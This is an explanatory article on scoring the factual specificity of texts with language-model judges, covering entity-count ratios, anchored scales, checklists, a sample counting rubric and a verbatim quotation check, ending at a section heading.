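# Language models as judges of factual specificity: rubrics, verbatim quotation and known failures

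## What a specificity score measures

A specificity score measures how much concrete, checkable detail a text contains, whether or not the detail is true. "Sales in Poland rose 4% in March 2025" would score higher than "sales rose in some markets recently". (Statisticians use "specificity" for something unrelated, the true-negative rate of a test.) A detail is one counted item, such as a date, a sum of money, a name or a place. Density is the number of details divided by the length of the text, usually in words, and it allows a fair comparison between a paragraph and a long report.

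Researchers have scored texts for specificity for more than a decade, first by hand or with small programs and more recently with large language models. A language model used to score or label a text is called a judge, and its written instructions on what to look for and how to score it are called a rubric. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) traces rubrics to educational measurement and sorts them by how finely they divide the task. A holistic rubric produces one overall score, an analytic rubric produces a separate score for each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric produces a yes or no for each of many small statements, such as "the text gives the year of opening". According to *PReMISE* (2026), a judge with a written rubric is now the usual substitute for a human grader of open-ended writing. The same paper treats the rubric as part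 of the measuring instrument, so changing the rubric changes what the score measures, even if the model stays the same.

### Why people score texts for detail

Vague text is hard to check. "Economic conditions may affect our results" fits any company in any year, and hardly any later event could show it to be wrong. Since 2005, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) has required American companies to include a section of such warnings, called risk factors, in their annual reports. Critics soon called the section boilerplate. An SEC reviewer told Eagle Materials, a building-materials supplier, that its note about pension assets was "too broad and generic". In 2015 investors sued the retailer Wayfair for discussing competition without naming its competitor Overstock. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016) cite both cases in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures* and argue that specific disclosures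 are easier to verify after the fact.

Researchers use language models to score specificity because there is so much text to rate. In *Same Text, Different Numbers*, Boustanifar and Mansouri (2026) scored managers' answers to analysts in 1,946 earnings calls, the conference calls in which companies discuss their results. The answers average about 3,900 words a call, or some 7.6 million words in all. At 250 words a minute, one person would need around 500 hours just to read them once.

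### Specific, true, relevant, complete

Take three versions of one sentence:

- The Eiffel Tower opened in the nineteenth century.
- The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889.
- The Eiffel Tower opened in 1887.

The Eiffel Tower opened in May 1889, so it is true to say that it opened in the nineteenth century or that it opened in 1889. Saying that it opened in 1887, the year construction began, is false but just as specific as giving the correct year. A scorer given only the sentence has no grounds for scoring 1889 and 1887 differently, and it should score both above "the nineteenth century".

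Truth therefore requires a separate measure. Factual precision is the share of a text's checked claims that the evidence supports. A text made up of all three sentences has a factual precision of two thirds, while one with only the first has perfect precision but gives the reader very little information. Checking claims against evidence requires its own methods, and counting details, however carefully, can't replace it.

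Adding detail to a claim can make it less likely to be true, but never more likely. The claim that a tower opened in 1889, for example, can't be more probable than the claim that it opened in the nineteenth century, because the first implies the second. *Narrowing the Knowledge Evaluation Gap* (Yona, Aharoni and Geva, 2024) gives an example from ChatGPT. When asked in December 2023 when Mark Bils was born, it gave answers including 22 March, 19 May and 15 August 1958. Every answer had the right year but the wrong day (the correct date is 1 December), so "1958" alone would have been a better answer.

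Their remedy is to grade an answer against an ordered list of correct answers, from the finest to the coarsest, and to give it two marks. Accuracy is 1 if the answer matches any entry on the list and 0 otherwise. Informativeness is

exp(−λ(i − 1)),

where i is the position of the finest entry that matches, and λ sets how fast the reward falls as answers get coarser. An answer that matches nothing gets 0. With λ at 0.5, say, the full date earns 1, the month and year 0.61, and the year alone 0.37. A wrong full date earns 0 on both marks, although a bare specificity score would put it level with the right one.

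Specificity is also separate from relevance and completeness. "The Eiffel Tower opened in 1889" is specific and true, but useless to someone who asked how tall it is. A specific text can also be incomplete. A company can describe three small risks with names, dates and sums, omit the one that will ruin it, and still score well. Hope and colleagues define specificity as the level of detail given that the firm has decided to disclose a risk at all. They also assume that firms may withhold detail but can't supply false or misleading content, which is a tolerable assumption for filings that regulators read and investors sue over, but a poor one for text in general.

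### Counting by program

The simplest measure that predates judges is a ratio. Hope and colleagues count seven kinds of item and divide by length:

entity ratio = (persons + locations + organisations + percentages + sums of money + times + dates) ÷ total words.

The score is the number of specific items in a text divided by the number of words. A named-entity recogniser, a program that marks stretches of text as names, dates and so on, counts the items. "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" has two in nine words, a ratio of 0.22. If "one of our geographic segments" replaces China and "one supplier" replaces Microsoft, the ratio drops to zero. Over 14,865 annual reports, the average for the risk section was 0.054, or about five items per hundred words. Boustanifar and Mansouri, who reuse the measure, list durations as a category where the original lists times.

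To test whether the ratio matched what readers mean by "specific", the researchers asked accounting students to rate risk sections from 1 to 5, sampling equally from each fifth of the ratio's range. Average ratings rose steadily with the ratio, and the correlation across 94 individual ratings was 0.51 (0 means no linear relation and 1 a perfect one). The ratio and the ratings agree to some extent, but roughly three quarters of the variation in the ratings remains unexplained. Some of the gap may come from the instructions, because the students had to judge from the meaning of the text whether the information could apply to other firms, while the program computed the ratio only by counting.

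The ratio captured something investors respond to, but the effect was small. When the ratio was one standard deviation higher, the share-price move around the filing date was 0.08 percentage points larger, compared with an average move of 4%. Most of the effect came from numerical items, especially sums of money and dates. Names of people, places and organisations made no statistically significant difference. A count that weights every detail equally may therefore combine details that differ considerably in usefulness.

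Other programs measure specificity from the words themselves. A scorer in Arthur Bench, an evaluation toolkit from the company Arthur, computes a score from 0 to 1 using a fixed list of vague words, the rarity of the words in the text, and the number of proper nouns and numerals. *Fast and Accurate Prediction of Sentence Specificity* (Li and Nenkova, 2015) presents Speciteller, a tool that learns its scale from labelled and unlabelled examples. In an illustration from the University of Pennsylvania, Speciteller gives 0.05 to a sentence about evidence of cheating in "several states" and 0.90 to one about California's education department and erasures at 40 schools.

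Both of those sentences read like newspaper copy, and Speciteller was trained on news. Its scale doesn't transfer well to other kinds of text. When *Predicting Specificity in Classroom Discussion* (2019) applied the tool to remarks made in class, the best cut-offs between low, medium and high were 0.02 and 0.78, so a remark scoring 0.03 counted as medium. *Domain Agnostic Real-Valued Specificity Prediction* (Ko, Durrett and Li, 2018) addressed this problem by adapting a scorer to three kinds of text for which it had no labelled examples. The adapted scorer's average error was 50% to 68% lower than that of the best system trained on news.

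*Granuscore* (Ellinger, Fichtl and colleagues, May 2026) measures granularity, which is closely related to specificity. Granularity is the level at which a text refers to things. For example, a text can refer to the same person as Tony Hawk, a skateboarder or a sportsman, from finest to coarsest. The paper uses an example to separate granularity from specificity. Adding "and set a new record" to "The skateboarder won the competition" makes the sentence more specific, but the skateboarder and the competition stay at the same level of granularity. Often the two change together. *Sentence Specificity Scores for Collaborative Technical Documentation* (2026) gives the example of replacing "software" with "nginx", the name of a web server, which makes a sentence both finer-grained and more specific.

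Granuscore uses embeddings, which are lists of numbers that place each word or phrase as a point in a space. The embedding model was trained on WordNet, a database that arranges words from general to particular, and it places general concepts near the centre of the space and particular ones towards the edge. The program measures each phrase's distance from the centre, compares the phrase with 999 fixed reference entities, and feeds the results to a set of decision trees. It then converts their output to a percentile among about 119,000 WordNet nouns. A sentence's score is the average over its phrases, and a low score means fine detail. "Tony Hawk was born in San Diego" scores 29. Replacing San Diego with California raises the score to 40, and replacing it with the United States raises it to 55. "A sportsman was born in the United States" scores 82.

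Ellinger and colleagues tested the method on pairs of answers whose order from fine to coarse was already known. Granuscore ordered 83.8% of pairs correctly, compared with 76.8% for GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model from 2025 used as a judge. Granuscore had the advantage of training on other answers from the same dataset, but distance from the centre alone, without that training, still ordered 80.8% correctly. The judge scored lower partly because it repeatedly gave several answers the same level. A single small model is weak evidence about current judges, but the result shows that a program that needs little compute and is built to measure one narrow property can outperform a general-purpose model.

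### What a judge adds, and what it costs

A program of this kind counts only the categories its makers chose in advance. One of the low-scoring examples that Hope and colleagues print is a 2010 risk section from the manufacturer Tennant. It lists steel, rubber, lead and petroleum-based resins as materials the company depends on. Most readers would call these details specific, but none of them belongs to the seven categories, so they lower the entity ratio by adding words without adding entities.

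Adding a line to the rubric can correct how a language model judge scores specificity, without labelled examples or new code. The rubric can include instructions to count a repeated name once, ignore details irrelevant to the question, or explain the score. It can also describe details that don't fit a neat category, such as a named step in a procedure.

Language-model judges cost money to run, but their larger drawback is that their scores are less stable. Boustanifar and Mansouri used seven models to score 1,946 calls on thirteen measures, which produced 177,086 scores. They chose inexpensive models because studies of this size usually do. An entity recogniser of a given version returns the same count on every run, and anyone can repeat it, while a judge's score depends on which model is used, and different judges often agree poorly on the same text.

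### The statistics used to compare scorers

Rank correlation measures whether two scorers put texts in the same order. The usual version, Spearman's, runs from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). When there are no ties it equals

1 − 6Σd² ÷ (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of texts and d is the difference between a text's two ranks. Suppose two scorers rank five texts and differ only in swapping the first with the second and the fourth with the fifth. Four of the differences are 1, their squares add up to 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. Only order matters, so a judge that finds exactly twice as many details as another in every text still has a correlation of 1 with it.

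Boustanifar and Mansouri found a rank correlation of 0.55 between the entity ratio and the average specificity score of their seven judges. Ellinger and colleagues report that sentence length alone has a correlation of 0.67 with human specificity ratings for news sentences and 0.45 for Twitter. Longer sentences have more room for detail, so a specificity scorer that can't beat a word count hasn't been shown to measure anything more than length, even if its correlation looks respectable alone.

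Precision and recall describe how well a scorer finds individual items. If a text contains ten details and a judge lists eight items, of which six are real details, its precision is 6/8, or 75%, and its recall is 6/10, or 60%. Either can be high while the other is low. *Effective Performance Measurement* (2026) reports that when human checkers reviewed performance figures that language models had extracted from earnings calls, precision was 79.7%, so about one extracted item in five was wrong. Any figures the models missed would lower recall instead. This kind of precision also differs from factual precision, because a judge that lists "1887" as a date has found a real detail even if the claim around it is false.

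Chance-corrected agreement, or kappa, allows for the fact that two graders will sometimes agree by luck. Suppose two graders each label 90% of sentences "specific" without reading them. They will agree on about 82% of sentences (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), which sounds impressive and means nothing. Cohen's kappa subtracts that expected agreement and rescales what is left:

κ = (observed − expected) ÷ (1 − expected).

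Kappa is 0 when graders agree only as often as they would by chance, and 1 when they agree perfectly. In *LexRubric* (2026), a test of language models on legal questions, three legal experts and a judge applied the same rubric items to the same answers. They agreed on 79.36% of items on average, with a kappa of 0.589. These figures imply that chance alone would have produced agreement on about half the items.

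## Writing the rubric: what to count and how to score it

The author of a specificity rubric has to settle what counts as a detail before any judge starts counting. An invented passage of 29 words shows how much depends on this:

> In March 2025 Calder Freight opened a depot in Leeds, its third in northern England. It cost about £12 million and employs 140 people. Turnover rose sharply last year.

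Suppose a judge counts details using the seven categories of the entity ratio: persons, organisations, places, percentages, sums of money, dates, and times or durations. Five details are clear: March 2025, Calder Freight, Leeds, northern England and £12 million. The density is 5/29, or 0.17. A judge that also counts "last year" as a date gets six details and a density of 0.21, and one that counts "140 people" as well gets seven and 0.24. The highest score is 40% above the lowest, but none of these judges has made an obvious mistake, because the list of categories doesn't settle whether "last year" or "140 people" should count.

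### Choosing the categories

Hope and colleagues chose the seven categories for company filings, and other subjects need other lists. For answers about natural hazards such as wildfires and ice storms, *SCORE* (Shomee, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) looks for the hazard, its location, the timeline and the intensity. For medical answers, BioCypher's *LLM Rubric Traits*, part of the documentation for the evaluation tool Karenina, includes an item that accepts a trial name, a study author, a publication year, a numerical result or a guideline. The three lists have little in common beyond dates.

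A short list misses details that any reader would call specific. Adding closed categories is safer than adding a catch-all such as "any other concrete detail", which makes the judge decide what "concrete" means when the list was supposed to define it. Two additions would cover many of the missed details. They are other quantities, which includes "140 people", and other proper names, which includes products, laws and events. The steel and rubber in Tennant's risk section would still go uncounted, so a rubric for manufacturers might also add raw materials.

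The judge should also label each detail with its category, so that researchers can later drop a category and recalculate the score without running the judge again. Separate totals for each category are also useful because investors in Hope and colleagues' study responded to sums of money and dates but not measurably to names.

### What counts as one detail

The counting prompt that Boustanifar and Mansouri gave their judges treats a whole name or numerical expression as one unit, so "Apple Inc.", "$10 million" and "three years" each count once. The judge then divides the total by the number of words, so the numerator and denominator are in different units. A text consisting only of "Apple Inc." scores 0.5, although both its words are specific. In the Calder passage, the five clear details take up nine of the 29 words, so dividing specific words by total words would give 0.31 instead of 0.17.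 The prompt labels the numerator "Number of Specific Words", and a judge that took the label literally would count nine.

Counting whole names is still better, because counting words would score "Department for Environment, Food and Rural Affairs" seven times as high as "Defra", the abbreviation for the same ministry. However, the result isn't a share of anything, so it can't be read as "17% specific". Expressing it as details per hundred words, about 17 for the Calder passage, avoids the confusion.

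Some combinations need their own rules. "University of Leeds" counts as one organisation, and the place inside the name earns no extra credit. A range such as "£10 million to £12 million" counts as one sum. "2025", "March 2025" and "3 March 2025" each count as one date, so a more precise date doesn't raise the count. Splitting dates into day, month and year would reward that precision, but one full date would then count as much as three company names. Where granularity matters, it is cleaner to measure it separately.

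### Settling the borderline cases

A workable rule is to count a relative date only if the text gives the date it is measured from. This includes "two years after the 2019 flood", which lets the reader work out the year, but excludes "last year", which identifies a year only for someone who knows when the author wrote the passage. The date of another event in the passage, such as the opening of a depot in March 2025, doesn't establish when it was written. If the texts are filings or news stories with known dates, the rubric's author can give the judge each text's date and count phrases like "last year".

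Human graders also disagree about expressions of time. Shomee and colleagues had two people mark whether the details in each of 50 answers matched the source documents. The pairs agreed on the hazard for 92% of answers, on the location for 86% and on the intensity for 78%, but on the timeline for only 52%. One answer referred to the next "30 to 50 years", a range that appeared in none of the sources. The human annotators marked the timeline "yes" because the answer gave one. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, marked it "N/A" because the wording was vague, and Qwen3-8B, a small open model from Alibaba, marked it "no" because the sources didn't confirm it. They disagreed partly because a single label covered two questions, whether the text contains a timeline and whether the evidence supports it. A specificity rubric should ask the judge only the first question.

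Readers can check a rounded figure such as "about £12 million" far more easily than "millions of pounds". The rubric can therefore count any figure that states a value, in digits or in words, even if "about", "nearly" or "more than" comes before it. Words such as "several", "dozens" and "sharply" don't count because they state no value.

Plain counts such as "140 people" fall outside the seven categories. But the counting prompt says to count each "numeric expression" as one unit, and a judge could easily read that as covering any number, even though the examples are all percentages, sums, dates or durations. An explicit rule would count a number together with the thing it counts or measures, and leave out ordinals, page numbers and list numbering. Under that rule "its third" is not a detail, even though a reader could check whether the Leeds depot really is the third. The rule excludes ordinals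 because in most prose "first" and "second" only put the writer's points in order.

Repeated names can inflate a score without adding information. If the second sentence of the passage began "Calder Freight's Leeds depot cost" instead of "It cost", the passage would have 32 words. Counting every mention would raise the number of clear details from five to seven and the density to 0.22. Counting each name once would leave five details and lower the density to 0.16, which is more sensible because the longer version adds no information. The counting prompt is unclear on this point, though its reference to "instances" suggests that every mention counts. The better rule is to count a name once, including its short forms, and to count a number again only when it measures something else. Under this rule, density tends to fall in longer texts because they repeat the same people and places, so comparisons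 work best between texts of similar length.

Details copied from the question are the easiest to overlook. If someone asks why Calder Freight opened a depot in Leeds, any answer can easily repeat both names. Without them, the passage has three clear details instead of five. In the 30-to-50-year case, the answering model likewise copied the range from the timeline in the user profile it was given. To ignore copied details, a judge needs the question and any profile that came with it.

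Under these rules, the Calder passage has six details (the five clear ones and "140 people") and a density of 0.21. A judge that counted "last year" instead of "140 people" would also get six details and a density of 0.21. Readers can't see this difference from the total alone, so the judge should also list the details it counted.

### A holistic score

In the simplest design, the judge reads the whole text and gives it a single score. In Boustanifar and Mansouri's holistic prompt, the judge acts as an analyst and may use only the text supplied. The prompt defines specificity as concrete, verifiable and precise information, as opposed to general or vague statements, and treats the same seven kinds of detail as signs of it. The judge bases its score on their "overall prevalence", from 0.00 for a very vague text with no concrete details to 1.00 for a text dense with them. It also returns its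 confidence, from 0 to 1, and justifies the score in one or two sentences that state which kinds of detail were present or missing.

The prompt describes only the two ends of this scale, so each judge has to decide what 0.5 means. The prompt is also unclear about whether to score the total number of details or their density, because texts with "many" such elements should score higher but the top of the scale is for "dense" texts. A 3,900-word answer with 40 details has many of them, but only about one per hundred words. The Calder passage has only a handful, packed closely together. A judge could reasonably score either one higher.

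A holistic score needs only one short instruction and no decisions about what to count as a unit, and it lets the judge give little weight to trivial details that a count would treat like any other. It suits a rough first sorting of many texts, but is much less useful in a dispute over a single text because no one can trace a score of 0.7 back to particular words.

### An anchored scale

An anchored scale has a few levels, each with a description. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026), an open-source framework for grading with rubrics, takes a principle from educational measurement: each description should refer to something observable. A grader can check whether "the response cites at least three peer-reviewed sources", but has to decide what excellence is before applying "demonstrates excellent research". BioCypher similarly recommends describing levels 1, 3 and 5 of a five-point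 scale in concrete terms, or replacing the numbers with named classes where the levels have clear boundaries.

Naming the levels of a scale is not enough to make a judge score accurately. Rao and Callison-Burch tested Google's Gemini 3 Flash as a judge of specificity on 100 invented chatbot conversations. The scale's levels were "very vague", "somewhat vague", "moderately specific" and "very specific", plus "N/A" for questions that don't call for concrete advice. The judge rated all 21 of the moderately specific answers "very specific". Over the 81 answers for which neither the judge nor the reference label was "N/A", it chose the right level 39.5% of the time and came within one level 86.4% of the time. It overused the top level, rating 55 of the 81 answers "very specific" when only 25 had that reference label.

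The reference labels are open to question because a language model wrote both the labels and the conversations. A second round of labelling on half the set agreed with the first less on specificity than on satisfaction, helpfulness or naturalness. But the result fits the advice about anchors, since words like "moderately" and "very" leave the grader to decide where the boundary is.

Observable levels for specificity could use the share of sentences that contain at least one detail:

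- Level 0: no sentence contains a detail.
- Level 1: fewer than half of the sentences do.
- Level 2: at least half do, but not all.
- Level 3: every sentence does.

The Calder passage is at level 2 because its last sentence has no countable detail. If "last year" counted, the passage would move to level 3, so an anchored scale needs the same borderline rules as a count. The scale's main advantage is that people can apply it quickly and argue about it sensibly, which makes it a good choice when human graders also score some of the texts. Its main drawback is that it is coarse, so two texts at level 2 may contain very different amounts of detail.

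### A count divided by length

Boustanifar and Mansouri wrote their counting prompt as a more explicit version of the holistic one. It keeps the definition of specificity, turns the seven kinds of detail into a closed list, and limits the count to words and phrases that clearly fit one of those kinds. The judge returns the number of specific items, the ratio of that number to the total word count, its confidence, and a list of everything it counted. The list is the most useful part because a reader can check each item against the text.

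The division is the weak point because the judge has to use the total number of words but has no field in which to report it. An error in the total can be found only by working backwards from the ratio. The judge's totals ranged from about a tenth of the true figure to more than twice it. The judge should return the list and code should do the arithmetic, since a program can count words exactly with very little compute.

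Details can also be counted per sentence instead of per word, but this puts texts with short sentences at a disadvantage. The raw count is reasonable when all the texts are about the same length, as with answers limited to 200 words. Density is unreliable for very short texts, because one more detail raises the density of the Calder passage by 0.034, compared with 0.0003 for a call of 3,900 words. Density also falls whenever a writer adds a sentence of explanation, even a helpful one.

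A count gives the most traceable score and works on any text without preparation, but the score has to be compared with typical counts. The Calder passage's 0.17 is high by that standard, about three times the average that Hope and colleagues found for risk sections. A holistic score of 0.17 on a scale from 0 to 1 would instead mean that the passage was fairly vague.

### A checklist of expected details

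The three designs so far reward any detail, whether or not the question calls for it. A checklist instead lists the details that a good answer to the question should contain. It measures completeness as well as specificity because it can show that a detail is missing, which a count can't.

Shomee and colleagues use a short fixed list. They built 1,412 questions about threats to infrastructure, such as the effect of ice storms on buildings in Richland, South Carolina, and had language models answer them from research abstracts. The scoring has four steps:

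1. A model breaks the answer into single claims and extracts any hazard, location, timeline and intensity from each.
2. Three judges label each of the four for each claim. "Yes" means that the claim contains the detail and the abstracts support it, "no" means that the claim contains it but the abstracts don't support it, and "N/A" means that the claim doesn't mention it. The majority label stands.
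3. For each kind of detail, a program calculates the share of "yes" labels among the claims that mention it.
4. The program combines the four shares with weights of 0.6 for hazard, 0.2 for location and 0.1 each for timeline and intensity.

For location, matching the state is enough. An answer about Richland County gets credit if an abstract discusses any place in South Carolina. This keeps the labelling manageable, but naming the county earns no more credit than naming the state.

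The handling of "N/A" can favour vaguer answers. The program leaves out any kind of detail that the answer never mentions, so an answer doesn't lose marks for lacking, say, an intensity. An answer of ten claims scores 1 if one claim names ice storms, with support from the abstracts, and the other nine contain no details. An answer that gives a hazard, a location, a timeline and an intensity scores 0.9 if the abstracts support all but the timeline. The vaguer answer scores higher because the formula measures how well the evidence supports the details present rather than how many there are. To measure expected detail, the formula would have to score a missing item as 0. The weights also favour details that the question already supplies, since the hazard and the location carry 80% of the total and the answering model usually receives both.

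A fixed list of four items suits questions that all have the same form, but varied questions each need their own checklist. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) describes GAMUT, a test of factual completeness with 1,813 questions about photographs, most of them taken with smart glasses. One photograph shows jollof rice, and the question is what the dish is, what its key ingredients are and how to prepare it.

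Each question has a structured plan, or meta-rubric, made up of five types of item:

- Simple knowledge is a single fact, such as the name of the dish.
- A strict list is a set in which every item is necessary, such as the core ingredients.
- A flexible list is a pool of acceptable items from which the answer needs only some.
- A process is a series of steps in a meaningful order.
- A relationship is a connection or contrast between two things.

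Every item also belongs to one of three tiers: answer-critical, valuable or context. Fixed rules then turn the plan into separate checks, because judges grade simple checks more consistently than complicated structures. A strict list becomes one check per item, and a process becomes one check per step plus a check on the order. An answer-critical flexible list of seven dishes becomes one answer-critical check that the answer mentions at least two of them, plus a valuable check for each dish. An answer that names two dishes meets the basic requirement, and naming more earns extra credit.

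A flexible list avoids two scoring errors. A plain checklist of seven named dishes would mark down an answer that gave only three excellent examples, and a count would accept any dish, even an irrelevant one. In GAMUT, 86% of the questions needed a flexible list, and 98% needed something more than isolated facts.

The judge gives each check one of four verdicts: met, partly met, missing or contradicted. The score for a tier is

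(M + 0.5P − 2C) ÷ (M + P + S + 2C),

where M, P, S and C are the numbers of checks with each verdict, in that order. Suppose a tier has four checks and the answer meets three. If the fourth detail is missing, the score is 3/4, or 0.75. If the answer gets it wrong, the score is (3 − 2)/(3 + 2), or 0.2. A wrong detail costs far more than a missing one, which discourages guessing. The overall score weights the critical tier at 0.6, the valuable tier at 0.3 and the context tier at 0.1, so an answer that covers only the critical details gets 0.6.

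Most of the marks that models lost on GAMUT were for omissions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest of the 14 models tested, at 58.7%, and it missed 29.2% of the checks while contradicting only 4.1%. A density score would have barely reflected those omissions. As judges, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.8 ranked all 14 models in the same order. But the rankings are based on averages over 1,813 questions, so they are much weaker evidence of whether two judges would agree on a single answer.

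Checklists take a lot of work to write. For GAMUT, a language model researched each question and drafted the rubric, and trained annotators then revised it in two rounds. For *ExpertLongBench*, Ruan, Nair and colleagues (2025) worked with specialists on checklists for 11 professional tasks, with between 5 and 41 items on average. The one for summarising legal cases took more than ten hours of expert time. Their judge first extracts whatever the answer contains for each item, or writes "N/A", and then compares it with an expert's answer. Models supplied something for over 67% of the items, but the best model's average score for matching the expert's content was 26.8%, so a filled-in item is weak evidence that its content is right. A checklist is worth the work when many texts answer the same question, or when a missing detail does real harm.

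### Wording an item

The wording of individual items matters in every design. *Rubricon* (Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues, 2026), a system that generates rubrics automatically, sets four conditions for each item: it should state explicitly what counts as passing, make sense without outside references, test only one requirement, and not depend on any other item. The last condition is necessary in *Rubricon* because the judge sees only one item and the response, not the original question. For the same reason, a check in GAMUT that begins "at least two of the following" has to list every acceptable option, without "etc.", and the drafting instructions rule out verbs such as "explain" and "discuss" in favour of "state" and "identify".

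BioCypher's item on medical evidence shows how to set a clear boundary. It lists what counts, such as a named trial, excludes the phrases most likely to be mistaken for evidence, such as "studies suggest", and specifies that one named source is enough. According to the same page, an item belongs in this kind of rubric only if the judge can decide it without knowing the correct answer. An item can therefore check whether the text names a trial, but not whether it names the right one.

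Tkachenko and colleagues argue that a rubric should have only as many items as it needs, because every item adds cost and another chance of a wrong verdict. They leave out items that any current model would pass and weight the rest 5, 3 or 1 by importance.

### A model rubric

The rubric below uses a count because a count works on any text and produces a list that others can check. An optional checklist follows for cases where the question is known. The wording should stay the same for every text in a comparison.

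> You will receive a text and sometimes the question it answers. List every detail in the text that belongs to one of the categories below. Use only the material you receive. Do not consider whether a detail is true, important or relevant.
>
> **Categories**
>
> 1. Person: the name of an individual.
> 2. Organisation: the name of a company, public body, team or other group.
> 3. Place: the name of a town, region, country, building or natural feature.
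> 4. Date or time: a year, month, day, decade, century or time of day.
> 5. Duration: a length of time with a number, such as "three years".
> 6. Money: a sum with a currency.
> 7. Percentage: a percentage, or a fraction such as "two thirds".
> 8. Other quantity: any other number together with what it counts or measures, such as "140 people" or "12 km".
> 9. Other proper name: the name of a product, law, event, publication or similar thing.
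>
> **Rules**
>
> 1. Count a whole name or numerical expression as one detail, however many words it has. Do not count a name inside another name.
> 2. Count a full date as one detail, and a range as one detail. Count a place followed by its region ("Leeds, West Yorkshire") as one detail.
> 3. Count a relative date only if the text gives the date it runs from. Count "two years after the 2019 flood" as one detail. Do not count "last year" or "recently".
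> 4. Count rounded figures such as "about £12 million". Do not count words that state no value, such as "several", "millions" or "sharply".
> 5. Count each name once, even if it reappears in a shorter form. Count a repeated number again only if it measures something different.
> 6. Do not count ordinals ("third"), page numbers or list numbering.
> 7. If you have the question, leave out every detail that already appears in it.
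> 8. If you are unsure whether something belongs to a category, put it under "doubtful" with a reason instead of in the list.
>
> **Answer**
>
> For each detail, give its exact words and its category number. If there are none, return an empty list. Do not count the words in the text or calculate a score.
>
> **Example**
>
> For the Calder Freight passage, without a question, the list is: March 2025 (4), Calder Freight (2), Leeds (3), northern England (3), about £12 million (6), 140 people (8). "Third", "sharply" and "last year" are not details.

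A program then counts the entries and the words, splitting the text at its spaces, and reports the total number of details, the total for each category and the number of details per hundred words. The example has 6 details in 29 words, or 20.7 per hundred. For texts of fewer than a hundred words, comparing totals is better than comparing densities. The score excludes the "doubtful" entries, but the rubric's author can use them to decide which rule to write next.

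For the checklist, the author writes one item for each detail that a good answer should contain and gives it a weight. If the question is what is known about Calder Freight's new depot, the items might be:

| Item | Weight |
|---|---|
| States the month or year of opening. "Recently" does not count. | 5 |
| Names the town or city where the depot is. A region alone does not count. | 5 |
| States what the depot cost, as an exact or rounded sum. | 3 |
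| States how many people work there. "A large workforce" does not count. | 3 |
| Names the location of at least one other Calder Freight depot. | 1 |

The judge marks each item present or absent and copies the words that decided it. The score is the weight of the items present divided by the total weight. The passage contains everything except the location of another depot, so it scores 16/17, or 0.94.

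## Making the judge quote each detail and checking the quotes

A reader can't audit a judge's count from the total alone. If the judge quotes each detail it counted, the reader can check whether each quotation appears in the text and whether it belongs in the count. The first check, called a verbatim check, requires the quotation to match the text word for word, and a program can run it on thousands of texts without human help.

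A written explanation is a poor substitute for quotations. Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, point out that an explanation can look reasonable without reflecting how the judge reached its score. They list scores without checkable evidence as one of three recurring weaknesses of language-model judges.

A judge can quote from the scored text to show that a detail is there, or from a source that the text's claims are checked against to show what evidence exists for the detail. Suppose a passage says the Leeds depot cost "about £12 million", and a Calder Freight press release puts the cost at £11.6 million. Quoting the passage allows the sum to be counted as a detail, while quoting the press release helps a reader decide whether the sum is right. A specificity score needs only quotations from the scored text. If the judge sees both documents, the program should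 search for each quotation in the scored text alone, or it will count details that appear only in the press release.

### The procedure

The model rubric already asks for the exact words and category number of each detail. Checking them takes a few additions:

1. A program splits the text into sentences and numbers them.
2. The judge receives the numbered sentences with the rubric. For each detail it returns a category number, a sentence number and the exact words. The instructions add: "Copy the words exactly as they appear, including any mistakes. Do not shorten, correct or complete them."
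3. The program normalises the sentence and the quotation in the same way. It turns curly quotation marks into straight ones and every run of spaces or line breaks into a single space.
4. The program searches for the quotation in the sentence with that number. A match counts only if it starts and ends at the edge of a word or number.
5. The program rejects entries that don't match and keeps them in a separate list.
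6. It merges duplicates.
7. It calculates the total and the density from the remaining entries.

Without normalising, a search can fail because of differences a reader can't see. For example, a word processor may put a non-breaking space between "£12" and "million", which looks like an ordinary space but is a different character. The program should leave letters, digits and other punctuation unchanged.

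The rule about edges in step 4 prevents false matches. "40 people" occurs inside "140 people", and "5%" occurs inside "2.5%", so a plain search would accept both as quotations even when those figures aren't in the text. The program must therefore check that the number doesn't continue on either side of the match, counting currency signs and decimal points as part of the number.

Sometimes the judge copies the words correctly but gives the wrong sentence number. If the quotation occurs exactly once in the whole text, the program can safely correct the number. If it occurs several times, the program can't determine which occurrence the judge quoted and should treat the entry as a failure.

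Two entries are duplicates if they cover the same characters or, under the rubric, if they repeat a name in different sentences. Short forms of names are harder to merge. A program could treat "Calder" as a repeat of "Calder Freight" because the longer name contains the shorter one, but the same rule would merge "York" with "New York". It's safer for the program to list such pairs for a person to read. Repeated numbers in different places should stay as separate entries, because a string search can't show whether they measure different things.

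### The Calder passage, with two mistakes

With its sentences numbered, the passage looks like this:

> 1. In March 2025 Calder Freight opened a depot in Leeds, its third in northern England.
> 2. It cost about £12 million and employs 140 people.
> 3. Turnover rose sharply last year.

Suppose the judge returns seven entries, of which one has altered wording and one is a duplicate:

| Quotation | Category | Sentence | Result of the search |
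|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 4 (date) | 1 | Match |
| Calder Freight | 2 (organisation) | 1 | Match |
| Leeds | 3 (place) | 1 | Match |
| northern England | 3 (place) | 1 | Match |
| £12m | 6 (money) | 2 | No match |
| 140 people | 8 (other quantity) | 2 | Match |
| Leeds | 3 (place) | 1 | Match, but a duplicate |

The program rejects "£12m", merges the two entries for Leeds and counts five details in 29 words, or 17.2 per hundred. Without the check, the count would have been seven, or 24.1 per hundred. The correct count under the rubric is six, or 20.7 per hundred. The check therefore removed one error, the repeated Leeds entry, but also one real detail, the sum of money, which the judge had found but miscopied.

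The best remedy is to send the rejected entry back to the judge once, with the sentence it cites, and ask again for the exact words. If the judge returns "about £12 million", the count becomes six. If the second attempt also fails, the entry stays out. The number of rejected entries should appear beside the score, because a text with many rejections probably has too low a count.

Semin, Dušek and Kasner (2026) warn in *Strategies for Span Labeling with Large Language Models* that accepting near matches can introduce new errors. "£13 million" differs from "£12 million" by one character in eleven but is a different sum, while "£12m" is seven characters shorter and means the same thing. A string-similarity rule loose enough to accept the abbreviation would also accept the wrong figure.

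### What a match proves

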